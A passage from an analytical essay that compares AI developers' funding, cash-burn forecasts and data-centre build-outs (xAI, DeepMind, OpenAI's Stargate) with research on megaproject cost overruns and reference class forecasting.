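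xAI therefore doesn't clearly fit OpenAI's pattern. The comparison is a weak test, because xAI made the forecast when the year was nearly half over, and OpenAI's forecasts for the current year were also accurate until 2026. Reports of xAI's longer-range forecasts are too sparse to show whether those rose in the same way.

xAI's difficulty was revenue, which was only $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, little more than a tenth of the cash it was burning each month. Investors kept funding it, and in January 2026 it raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. At the 2025 burn rate, the $20 billion would have lasted nearly two years.

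In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI with its own shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk said the two companies would build data centres in orbit. xAI had just raised money, so an immediate lack of cash can't explain the sale. But it was spending far more than it earned, and the merger gave it a parent with an established business and an upcoming share offering.

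That offering took place in June. SpaceX raised $75 billion at first, and a total of $85.7 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The comparable figures for Anthropic are $81.3 billion and $93.5 billion. SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, so its total can't be counted as money raised for AI. Since the merger, xAI has had no runway of its own, and its spending depends on how Musk divides SpaceX's money. SpaceX is now also one of Anthropic's compute suppliers, so one of Grok's main competitors helps pay for SpaceX's data centres.

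### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, long before training a model cost billions. DeepMind had almost no revenue at the time. Hassabis has since explained that he wanted to spend his time on research instead of raising money, and that Google had the computers he needed.

As part of the sale, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee its use of the technology. Google never named the board's members. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes one meeting, in 2015, after which Google dropped the idea.

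DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure, like those non-profit groups use, because they believed no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

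The founders had so little leverage partly because DeepMind depended on Google's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and in the same year Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, nearly three times the reported purchase price. Most of DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. To leave, DeepMind would have needed Google's consent and another funder willing to cover losses on that scale.

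DeepMind had no financing shortfall in the ordinary sense, because Google could easily afford to fund it and kept doing so. The ethics board failed because Google lost interest in it and nobody could make Google keep its word. A developer can avoid depending on outside funders by joining a rich parent company, but the parent then decides which of the developer's promises to keep.

### Developers that gave up independence

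Three well-funded start-ups stopped competing to develop frontier AI within five months in 2024. In each case, a large technology company hired the founders and many of the researchers and paid to license the start-up's technology. The start-up continued under new leadership with a narrower aim.

Inflection, which Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google, made a chatbot called Pi. It had raised about $1.5 billion, most of it in June 2023, and planned a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff and agreed to pay roughly $650 million, largely for a licence. Inflection probably still had money, since its big funding round had been only nine months earlier. But it had no way to earn any, because Pi was free and had far fewer users than ChatGPT. It would have struggled to justify the next, larger round to investors. High costs made the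 business fail sooner, but its weakness was also a problem.

The link to capital is clearest at Adept, which was building software agents for office tasks and had raised about $415 million. When Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and much of his team in June 2024, Adept said its original plan would have required "significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". It kept its agent product and gave up building general models.

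Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, had raised far less, about $190 million, though around 20 million people used it each month. In August 2024 Google rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and paid a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI then stopped training large models from scratch. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive" and was very hard to finance even on a big start-up's budget. The price suggests that the deal also happened because Google badly wanted Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern language models and owned a large part of the company.

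Departing founders have an incentive to blame costs, because that reflects better on them than a product that didn't sell. Investors also funded some companies that had achieved even less. Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, raised $1 billion that September without a product, a month after the Character.AI deal. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, both much smaller than OpenAI, stayed independent by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Rising costs forced every small developer to keep seeking money, but whether it got any depended on what investors thought of its people and prospects.

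## What research on megaprojects says about underestimated costs

In the 1970s, psychologists began to explain why people underestimate the cost of large projects. Since the 1990s, Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has collected planners' cost estimates and the actual costs for thousands of projects.

### The inside view and the outside view

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members wrote down how long they expected to take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used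 the result.

The members had taken the inside view, basing their estimates on the details of their own project. The outside view starts from what happened to similar projects. The expert had that information but didn't use it until somebody asked. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of their own project despite knowing that similar ones overran.

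Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured how much people underestimate the time a task will take in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses, and when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. On average, the students' best guess was 34 days, their worst case was 49, and the time they actually took was 56. Only 30% finished by the date of their best guess. In a later experiment in the paper, students predicted when they would complete a computer assignment. Remembering how earlier assignments had gone made their predictions more realistic only when they also had to explain how that experience applied to the new task.

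The participants in these experiments worked alone on small tasks and had no funder to persuade. Because planners of tunnels and railways have funders to persuade, the experiments can explain only part of what goes wrong in large projects.

### How often large projects overrun

Flyvbjerg's first data set covered 258 transport projects. Adjusted for inflation, rail projects cost an average of 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. The database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Its best-known figure is that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both (strategy+business, *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*).

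That figure combines cost overruns and delays. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book also reports that nearly 48% of projects finish on budget and 8.5% finish both on budget and on time. So about 40% finish on budget but late, and just over half cost more than planned.

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types, measuring each from the final decision to invest and excluding inflation. The table shows 14 of the types.

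| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 17% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
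| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The average across all 11,011 projects works out at about 52%, below the 62% in the book. Both figures depend heavily on the mix of projects, and nearly half of the 11,011 are in IT.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the ranking by how much builders can repeat standard parts. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, while engineers design most nuclear plants for one site. The explanation is plausible, but their test is weak because they had no independent measure of repeatability. Instead, they labelled the four project types with the smallest overruns "modular natives" and then found that these had smaller overruns than the rest.

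### The extreme tail in IT

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) concluded that IT carries more extreme cost risk than any of the other 22 project types, even though most IT projects keep to their budgets. According to Percival's summary of the article, only 41% of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects. But about 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over, and their average overrun was 453% (the book gives 447%). If that figure is right and the average across all IT projects was 73%, the other 82% must have finished about 12% under budget on average, which means the 18% account for the entire average overrun.

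The average cost overrun for IT projects is unstable because a few extreme cases can move it a long way. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports an average of 27% in a sample of 1,471 projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports 80% in a sample of 4,677. The samples also differ in ways other than size, which may explain part of the gap.

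The 2022 paper fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate. In a power law, the chance that actual cost divided by estimated cost exceeds some value *x* falls in proportion to

*x*<sup>−α</sup>

where a smaller α means more extreme cases. The paper's result corresponds to an α of about 1.3, which implies that roughly 41% of the projects that cost more than double their estimate cost more than four times as much. The 2026 comparison puts α for IT at 0.92. Below 1, the average is infinite in theory. No real project costs an infinite amount, because somebody eventually stops paying, but past averages then say little about how bad the next project could be. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of that line, so the claim that IT overruns have no stable average is less secure than the finding that extreme overruns are fairly common.

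Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail of extreme overruns arises because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part forces changes in many others. But most of the projects in their sample were small. The median budget was $700,000, and the worst overrun was on a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their records, so overruns may be worse than the sample shows.

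### Why estimates are too low

Flyvbjerg concludes that forecasters of transport project costs were biased and did not simply lack good data. Errors from poor data should average out near zero and shrink as methods improve. But actual costs exceeded forecasts on average, and forecasts became no more accurate in 70 years.

The conclusion fits IT less well. The median IT project in the 2022 sample came in on budget, and the median in private firms came in 10% under budget. If IT planners were generally optimistic, the typical project would run over budget too. They seem to estimate typical projects well but underestimate the chance of disaster.

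Flyvbjerg attributes bias to optimism, which *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes as self-deception, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to win approval or funding. Researchers can't tell the two apart from overrun figures alone, because both produce low estimates. The evidence for deliberate misrepresentation comes mainly from interviews with planners and later admissions. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote after leaving politics that for public works "the first budget is really just a down payment" (quoted by Friedemann in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*). Such admissions prove that deliberate misrepresentation happens, but not how often.

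*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that optimism dominates in small projects and misrepresentation in big ones, where more money and power are at stake. A planner who is merely optimistic will welcome better information, but one who is lying to win a grant needs a reason to stop, such as a penalty for misleading forecasts.

Selection can produce overruns even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose five projects will each cost £100 million, and their planners estimate £80 million, £90 million, £100 million, £110 million and £120 million. The estimates are right on average. A funder with money for two projects picks the two with the lowest estimates, expects to pay £170 million and ends up paying £200 million, an overrun of 18%. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), by Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau, makes this argument formally. The argument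 weakens Flyvbjerg's case against honest error, because he inferred bias from the fact that overruns don't average zero. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would need to know what the rejected projects would have cost, but those projects were never built.

Engineers often blame cost overruns on changes of scope. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* notes that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one that planners first costed. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, argues that the problem starts when planners underestimate how much work a project involves, and that the missing work later appears as a change of scope. Flyvbjerg likewise told the trade publisher KHL in *Megaprojects* that planners should allow for unexpected rock when tunnelling, because builders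 have met it many times before.

That reply works less well when the extra work wasn't always necessary and the client decided to buy more after seeing a chance to get more value. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who asked for each change and why, which a database of estimated and final costs doesn't include.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which means forecasting a project from the outcomes of similar past projects. The forecaster chooses a class of completed projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, and lists how far each one overran. The forecaster then decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and adds the matching percentage, called an uplift, to the planners' estimate.

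Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. The reference class for roads contained 172 projects, 80% of which overran by 32% or less. For a motorway expected to cost £100 million, a department that accepts a 20% chance of going over budget therefore adds an uplift of 32% and sets aside £132 million. If it accepts a 50% chance, it adds 15% and sets aside £115 million. The corresponding uplifts for rail are 57% and 40%. Planners may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate better than the people behind the earlier projects did.

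The first recorded use was on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the 57% uplift to the base cost and got £400 million. Most of that line opened in 2014, joined to a short city-centre stretch of another planned line. The combined route cost £776 million, while the approved budget had been £545 million for a longer route. The £400 million forecast was for a somewhat different route, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even the higher estimate was too low.

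Uplifts become very large when past projects include extreme overruns. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* calculates that a host city should add 118% to its bid budget for a 50% chance of avoiding an overrun, and 273% for an 80% chance. Olympic budgets typically add 10% to 15%.

Psychological experiments support the idea that people are less optimistic about their prospects when they first consider how they compare with others. New college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. Another group, asked first about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings 20% lower. For real projects, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference class forecasts, which are based on past projects, were more accurate than forecasts from two standard methods, provided that the past projects were similar enough.

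The main difficulty in reference class forecasting is finding similar projects. Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, in *The C-BA method*, cite work in which it performed worst of the methods compared for setting contingencies when the reference class was not specific enough, and a case study in which experts' own bias affected their choice of class. For a new technology, there may be no similar projects at all. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how Britain's fusion programme combines records from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport, though nobody knows whether fusion plants will behave like any of these.

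A fall in overruns after a government adopts the method does little to show that the method reduces costs. If the government adds 40% to every rail budget, fewer projects will exceed their budgets even if each one costs the same as it would have before. Flyvbjerg concedes that contractors may spend a reserve simply because it exists, so costs could even rise.

### The dispute over the baseline

Critics such as the engineering researcher Peter Love object to Flyvbjerg's choice of baseline estimate. They instead compare the final cost with the price at contract award, when the design is more settled, and find much smaller overruns. The size of the error depends on the baseline, as it does with OpenAI's successive forecasts.

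*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) shows how much planners can underestimate the cost of a road scheme at each of the government's three planning stages. To have an 80% chance of staying within budget, they had to add 44% to the estimate at the earliest stage, 34% at the middle stage and 14% at the last. By the last stage, the median estimate was about right.

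Flyvbjerg measures from the final decision to invest because he wants to know whether the people who decided to build were well informed. He also argues that contract prices are a poor baseline, since contractors bid too low to win the work. He could have reported much larger overruns by starting from the first business case. His baseline makes sense for judging the decision to build, but a lender who commits money only once the contracts are signed would learn more from Love's baseline.

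### Hirschman's defence of ignorance

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating a project's difficulties could be useful. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he described a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that planners built to use local bamboo. Soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found other supplies and began to test other plants, and the mill survived. Hirschman argued that the planners might never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble. Under his principle of the Hiding Hand, people underestimate both the difficulties they will face and their ability to solve them, so the errors can cancel out.

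Hirschman studied only eleven projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, used a much larger sample and found that his pattern was rare. Planners had usually underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits. In a related study of 2,062 projects, Flyvbjerg estimated that this happened in roughly four out of five. Rail projects, for example, attracted on average only about half the passengers forecast.

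Several researchers, including Lavagnon Ika, have disputed these tests. In his reply, *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg accepts that Hirschman's pattern exists but denies that it is typical. Mariani and colleagues interpret the later evidence as showing that both patterns occur and that neither explains everything.

Averages may also obscure part of Hirschman's point, because a few enormous successes could justify many disappointments. The Sydney Opera House went 1,400% over budget and became the symbol of its city. But planners can't tell beforehand which projects will succeed on that scale, and the people who benefit are often not the ones who paid.

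### How Eurotunnel's lenders became its owners

In 1986 the British and French governments gave a private company, Eurotunnel, the right to build and run the Channel Tunnel, on condition that it used no public money. Eurotunnel told investors in its 1987 prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost 80% more to build than forecast, after adjusting for inflation.

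Eurotunnel had arranged about £5 billion of loans from around 200 banks and £1 billion from shareholders. By late 1989 it could no longer show that this would be enough to finish the tunnel, and it needed the banks' permission to keep drawing on its loans. A refusal would have hurt both sides, because Eurotunnel had already spent the banks' money on a tunnel that would earn nothing until it was finished. In 1990 the banks agreed to lend about £1.8 billion more, and shareholders put in over £500 million.

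The Channel Tunnel opened in May 1994, a year late, and revenue also fell short. Forecasters had expected nearly 16 million Eurostar passengers in the first full year. Fewer than 3 million came, while ferry companies cut their fares. In September 1995 Eurotunnel stopped paying interest on most of its debt, which had reached about £8 billion. In the rescue that followed, the banks exchanged roughly £1 billion of that debt for 45.5% of the company, and the British and French governments extended Eurotunnel's right to run the tunnel to 2086.

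Even then the lenders did not have full control. In 2004 small shareholders, most of them French, voted out the entire board. In 2006 Eurotunnel got a French court to stop creditors from collecting while it negotiated. Creditors lost a great deal of money in the final settlement in 2007, which cut the debt by more than half but gave them the right to as much as 87% of the shares.

The cost overrun made Eurotunnel dependent on its banks, and lower passenger numbers than forecast then led to a transfer of ownership. Eurotunnel might have been able to carry the extra debt if traffic had matched its forecast. The case offers little support for Hirschman either, since Ricard Anguera's 2006 evaluation concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel.

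A body set up by the two governments controlled the tunnel's safety rules, and the banks had no power over them. During construction, this body made Eurotunnel widen the fire doors in its shuttle wagons, which added to the cost.

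## Whether AI spending fits the megaproject pattern

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, 5.6 times what it forecast in early 2025 and 2.6 times what it forecast that autumn. Those increases of 463% and 165% aren't directly comparable to the cost overruns in Flyvbjerg's database, where even nuclear power plants average 120%. The database compares actual costs with estimated costs, while cash burn is a company's costs minus what its customers pay.

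### The overrun in outlay

Because burn is the difference between two large numbers, spending and revenue, a modest percentage error in either can produce a much larger percentage error in burn. In autumn 2025, OpenAI forecast $30 billion of revenue and $17 billion of burn for 2026. If revenue matched the forecast but spending exceeded the plan by 10%, burn would be 28% higher than forecast.

Outlay is a fairer basis for comparison, and it can be roughly estimated by adding forecast revenue to forecast burn. For 2026, this gives $47 billion in the autumn 2025 forecast ($30 billion in revenue plus $17 billion in burn) and $80 billion in the December 2026 forecast ($35 billion plus $45 billion), an overrun of about 70%.

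| Forecast of 2026 made in | Burn | Overrun in burn | Implied outlay | Overrun in outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8bn | 463% | not known | not known |
| Autumn 2025 | $17bn | 165% | $47bn | 70% |
| Early 2026 | $25bn | 80% | $55bn | 45% |

The outlay figures are rough calculations from leaked forecasts, not numbers that OpenAI has published. The $80 billion is still a forecast, though only a few weeks of the year remain. OpenAI's third-quarter results allow a rough check. Dina reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, which implies costs of about $23.5 billion, including share awards that use no cash. An outlay of $80 billion would average $20 billion a quarter, which is plausible given those costs.

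An overrun of 70% is bad for a large project, but not extreme. It is close to the 73% average for IT projects and well above the 39% average for rail. Most projects do better than 70%, since about four fifths of IT projects and nearly three quarters of rail projects finish no more than 50% over budget. OpenAI also had less time to go wrong, because its autumn 2025 forecast extended only about 15 months ahead, while railway planners must estimate costs many years ahead.

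Nobody could have shown in 2025 which type of project was the right reference class for OpenAI. Adding the average IT overrun of 73% to $47 billion gives $81 billion, which is almost exactly the December figure, but only by luck. The average overrun for solar farms would have given $47 billion, and the one for nuclear plants $103 billion. Other frontier developers don't form a usable reference class either, because there are so few of them and their records differ. xAI, for instance, was burning cash more slowly in 2025 than it had forecast.

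### How a developer differs from a bridge

An AI developer can always decide to train a larger model, whereas the width of the river determines how far a bridge must span. OpenAI added $13 billion to its 2026 training budget within a few months, an amount equal to about two fifths of the $33 billion overrun in outlay.

Unexpected customers explain much less of the overrun. OpenAI kept 33 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025 after the direct costs of its service. If that margin held in 2026, serving the extra $5 billion of sales cost about $3.4 billion, a tenth of the overrun. The only published explanation for the remaining $17 billion or so is Yang's general reference to compute contracts and hardware.

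OpenAI also earns revenue from its existing models while it develops the next ones, whereas a toll bridge earns nothing until it opens. In Flyvbjerg's data, planners usually underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. OpenAI underestimated both. It now expects about 16% more revenue in 2026 than it did early in the year, and Anthropic's sales beat its forecasts by far more.

That departs from the megaproject pattern, though not completely. OpenAI missed its 2025 gross margin target by 13 points. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users in early 2026, when OpenAI had wanted a billion by the end of 2025. So OpenAI sold more than it expected, but each dollar of sales left less than expected for its other spending.

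The price of compute also changes. Shortages made emergency capacity expensive in 2025, but over longer periods better chips lower the price. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas, due to be complete in 2026, will hold the equivalent of 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that a 1.3-gigawatt site in Wisconsin, due in 2028, will hold the equivalent of 2.6 million. Each gigawatt would therefore do about 2.4 times as much computing after two years. A data centre that opens late may have better chips than planned, whereas delay doesn't improve a bridge. Dollar figures are therefore a poor measure of how much more computing OpenAI bought than it had planned.

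The last difference is that an inflated plan can be as useful to an AI developer as an understated cost, whereas the promoter of a public railway usually gains from a low cost estimate. A developer's forecasts are also sales documents, but its incentives conflict. Investors like small losses but also pay for ambition, and a chip supplier wants a customer with enormous plans. *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), published in MEED by analysts at the data company GlobalData, describes the huge data centre announcements of 2025 as partly a way to raise capital.

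### Optimism, understatement or expansion

The best evidence that OpenAI deliberately understated its costs would be an internal budget higher than the one it showed investors, or a habit of revealing bad news just after a funding round closed. Neither has come to light. The early 2026 forecasts came from internal documents. A company set on hiding its costs would have waited for its funding rounds to close, but The Decoder describes OpenAI as warning investors about the increase while it was negotiating a round of more than $100 billion. In December, it also gave investors the $45 billion forecast while it was still struggling to fill a much smaller round.

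This doesn't clear OpenAI entirely. By December, most of the 2026 cash burn had already happened, and investors would soon have learned of it anyway. The most suspect number is the cash surplus of about $40 billion that OpenAI kept forecasting for 2030 while it raised its forecasts of cash burn for the years before. That surplus makes the earlier losses look worthwhile, and nobody can check it for four years. The forecast might still reflect honest optimism.

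Optimistic forecasts should lead to surprises that cost the company money, such as OpenAI's low margin in 2025 after it misjudged demand. OpenAI also raised its estimate of 2026 cash burn at every revision, which suggests optimism because an unbiased forecaster should revise down about as often as up. However, a company that keeps expanding its plans will also keep raising its estimates, even if it costs each plan perfectly.

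Separating optimism from expansion would require knowing what the autumn 2025 plan would have cost if OpenAI had carried it out unchanged. The leaked forecasts give only dollar amounts, without details such as how many hours of chip time OpenAI meant to buy and at what price per hour. The training budget is strong evidence of expansion and the 2025 margin of misjudgement, but about half of the 2026 overrun can't be assigned to either.

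### What happened to the price of a Michigan campus

Data centres are easier to compare with Flyvbjerg's projects because they are buildings with a site plan and a completion date. Related Digital, a property developer, is building one in Saline Township, Michigan, for Oracle, which will fill it with chips for OpenAI to use. The companies announced it in 2025 as a $7 billion project. When Bank of America and its partners arranged the financing in April 2026, the price was $16 billion, an increase of 129% (Bank of America, 2026). Tolomia asked Related Digital about the difference and got no response (*A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, 2026).

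Rising prices can't account for much of the increase. Tolomia cites a forecast by the property firm JLL that average construction costs would rise 6% in 2026, and a survey in which about a fifth of respondents reported tender price rises of more than 15% in a year. Even a 15% rise would have brought $7 billion to only about $8 billion.

The original figure of $7 billion looks low for a campus of this size. The site will draw about 1.4 gigawatts, and ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* gives its computing capacity as more than 1 gigawatt. At JLL's average of $11.3 million per megawatt, the campus would cost between $11 billion and $16 billion, depending on which measure is used. Either the $7 billion covered only part of the work or somebody badly underestimated the cost, and the published record doesn't show which.

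Several other figures for the same campus are in circulation.

| Figure | Occasion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8bn | Settlement of a lawsuit over planning permission, 2025 | not stated |
| $7bn | First announcement, 2025 | not stated |
| $16bn | Financing, April 2026 | Construction and development |
| $56bn | Groundbreaking ceremony, June 2026 | The $16bn plus $40bn of equipment |
| $43bn | Request for a tax break, July 2026 | Land, buildings and other taxable property |

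The nearly twelvefold difference between the smallest and largest figures is not a cost overrun. Daily Press' *Saline data center brings out bigwigs* (2026) reports the $40 billion as Oracle's cost to fit out the buildings. That money pays for chips and networking that the site always needed. Planet Detroit (2026) also treats it as an addition to the $16 billion.

The size of Oracle's tax break depended heavily on which valuation the township used. Oracle asked the township to halve its property taxes for 12 years on a valuation of $43 billion. The township instead used the $4.8 billion from the settlement, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). Bridge Michigan estimates that this cut the tax break from $147 million a year to less than $20 million. Oracle stood to gain from a high figure, whereas a project's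 promoter usually has an incentive to give a low one.

Flyvbjerg would probably not count the rise from $7 billion to $16 billion as an overrun, because he measures from the final decision to invest. The April financing is the closest event to that decision in the public record, although building had already begun. Measured from then, the Michigan campus has no known overrun yet, and it will have one only if it costs more than $16 billion to build.

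### How many data centres are late

Estimates of delay vary widely, mainly because analysts count different projects. Sightline Climate, a research firm, expected 30% to 50% of the American AI data centres due in 2026 to slip or be cancelled. TechSpot explains that at least 16 gigawatts were due that year, but Sightline could find only about 5 under construction.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject that estimate. They think Sightline mostly counted speculative announcements, and they say satellite images show more than 5 gigawatts under construction at just two of the largest cloud companies. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival forecast. Over six months, they changed their forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than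 5% for sites that others build and rent out.

They are probably right about the announcements, but a steady forecast doesn't prove that data centres open when their builders promised, because SemiAnalysis had already discounted promises it thought unrealistic. In one of its examples, a developer new to American data centres planned to deliver 50 megawatts at a New Jersey site in four months. It took ten or eleven, which was still very fast for the industry but is a clear case of the planning fallacy.

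The most independent evidence comes from *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the US Federal Reserve. It uses construction records going back to 2003 and finds that developers abandoned about a third of planned data centres, but rarely after construction had started. Plans typically took about a year to reach construction, so it is unsurprising that 90% of the projects announced in 2025 had not started by June 2026, as MEED reports. The 149 projects from 2023 that had not started either are more significant, because they were well past the typical time.

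These findings are reasonably consistent. Many announced data centres are never built, most of those that start construction are finished, and some open late. Flyvbjerg's figures cover only projects that someone decided to build, so they include nothing comparable to the abandoned data centre plans.

### Stargate's delivery record

Stargate is a $500 billion programme to build data centres for OpenAI. President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX as partners. Six months later, The Decoder reported that the venture had not built or contracted for any data centres. It had scaled back its plan to invest $100 billion and now planned to build one small data centre by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. Quartz reported that Oracle's chief executive had told investors that "Stargate is not formed yet". OpenAI was meanwhile counting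 two Texas projects as part of Stargate, although SoftBank had no role in them.

The programme has since become much more substantial. In April 2026, Epoch AI found from satellite images and permits that work was under way at seven American sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts. It estimated that 0.6 gigawatts were running, all at Abilene, Texas, where construction had started before Stargate was announced. The table compares the companies' dates with Epoch AI's projections.

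| Site | Planned capacity | Companies' dates | Projected completion of the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Third and fourth buildings by March 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | First building in late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Operating by late 2026, later first half of 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | First building by October 2026 | Late 2028 |
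| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | not reported | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Complete in late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | not reported | Unknown |

Dates for a first building and for a whole site are easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware treats late 2026 as the deadline for the whole Shackelford County site and describes it as badly behind, since images from early April showed a building on only one of six cleared plots. Epoch AI found that the date applied to the first building, which was already getting its roof. The Ohio project, however, seems to have missed even its reduced goal for 2025. An image from February 2026 showed some cleared land and no large data centre.

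Abilene has the longest record. Crusoe, the builder, finished the first two buildings in 12 months, the fastest time the data firm Cleanview has measured. The next two were also meant to take 12 months, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that they were still not online after 15 months. Epoch AI had estimated in April that they were running. Cleanview relies on a press release from Crusoe, which had no reason to understate its own progress, so the later date is more likely to be right.

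Cleanview also reports that Crusoe's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, against $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips. This comparison overstates the gap, because Crusoe's figure includes gas power plants, while operators of grid-connected sites pay for power stations through their electricity bills. OpenAI's partners chose to build power plants to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. But Amazon's grid-connected site for Anthropic in Indiana passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, before Abilene did.

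Gas has also caused the worst delay. The New Mexico site was going to run on gas turbines, but state regulators doubted that the turbines' emissions would stay below a legal threshold. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026. Fuel cells also need gas, and the state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May, federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029. Epoch AI's September update, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, still projected late 2028.

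Flyvbjerg's theory that repetition keeps projects on budget fits the evidence here fairly well. Data halls are near-copies of one another, and Crusoe built the first ones at record speed, while the one-off power plants and pipelines ran into trouble. But the third and fourth buildings at Abilene were late, which counts against the theory because Crusoe should have been getting faster by then.

MEED reports that OpenAI and its partners also halted projects in Britain and Norway, and that Oracle moved several deliveries from 2027 to 2028. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, saying it would put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjoining site. Even so, Epoch AI judged in April that there was enough time to finish the American programme by 2029.

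These overruns and delays explain little of OpenAI's $45 billion burn, because six of the seven sites had no working capacity in April and partners are paying for much of the construction. A delay can even reduce OpenAI's burn for a while by postponing the rent, unless the company has to rent other chips at short notice.

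## How a financing shortfall shifts bargaining power to funders

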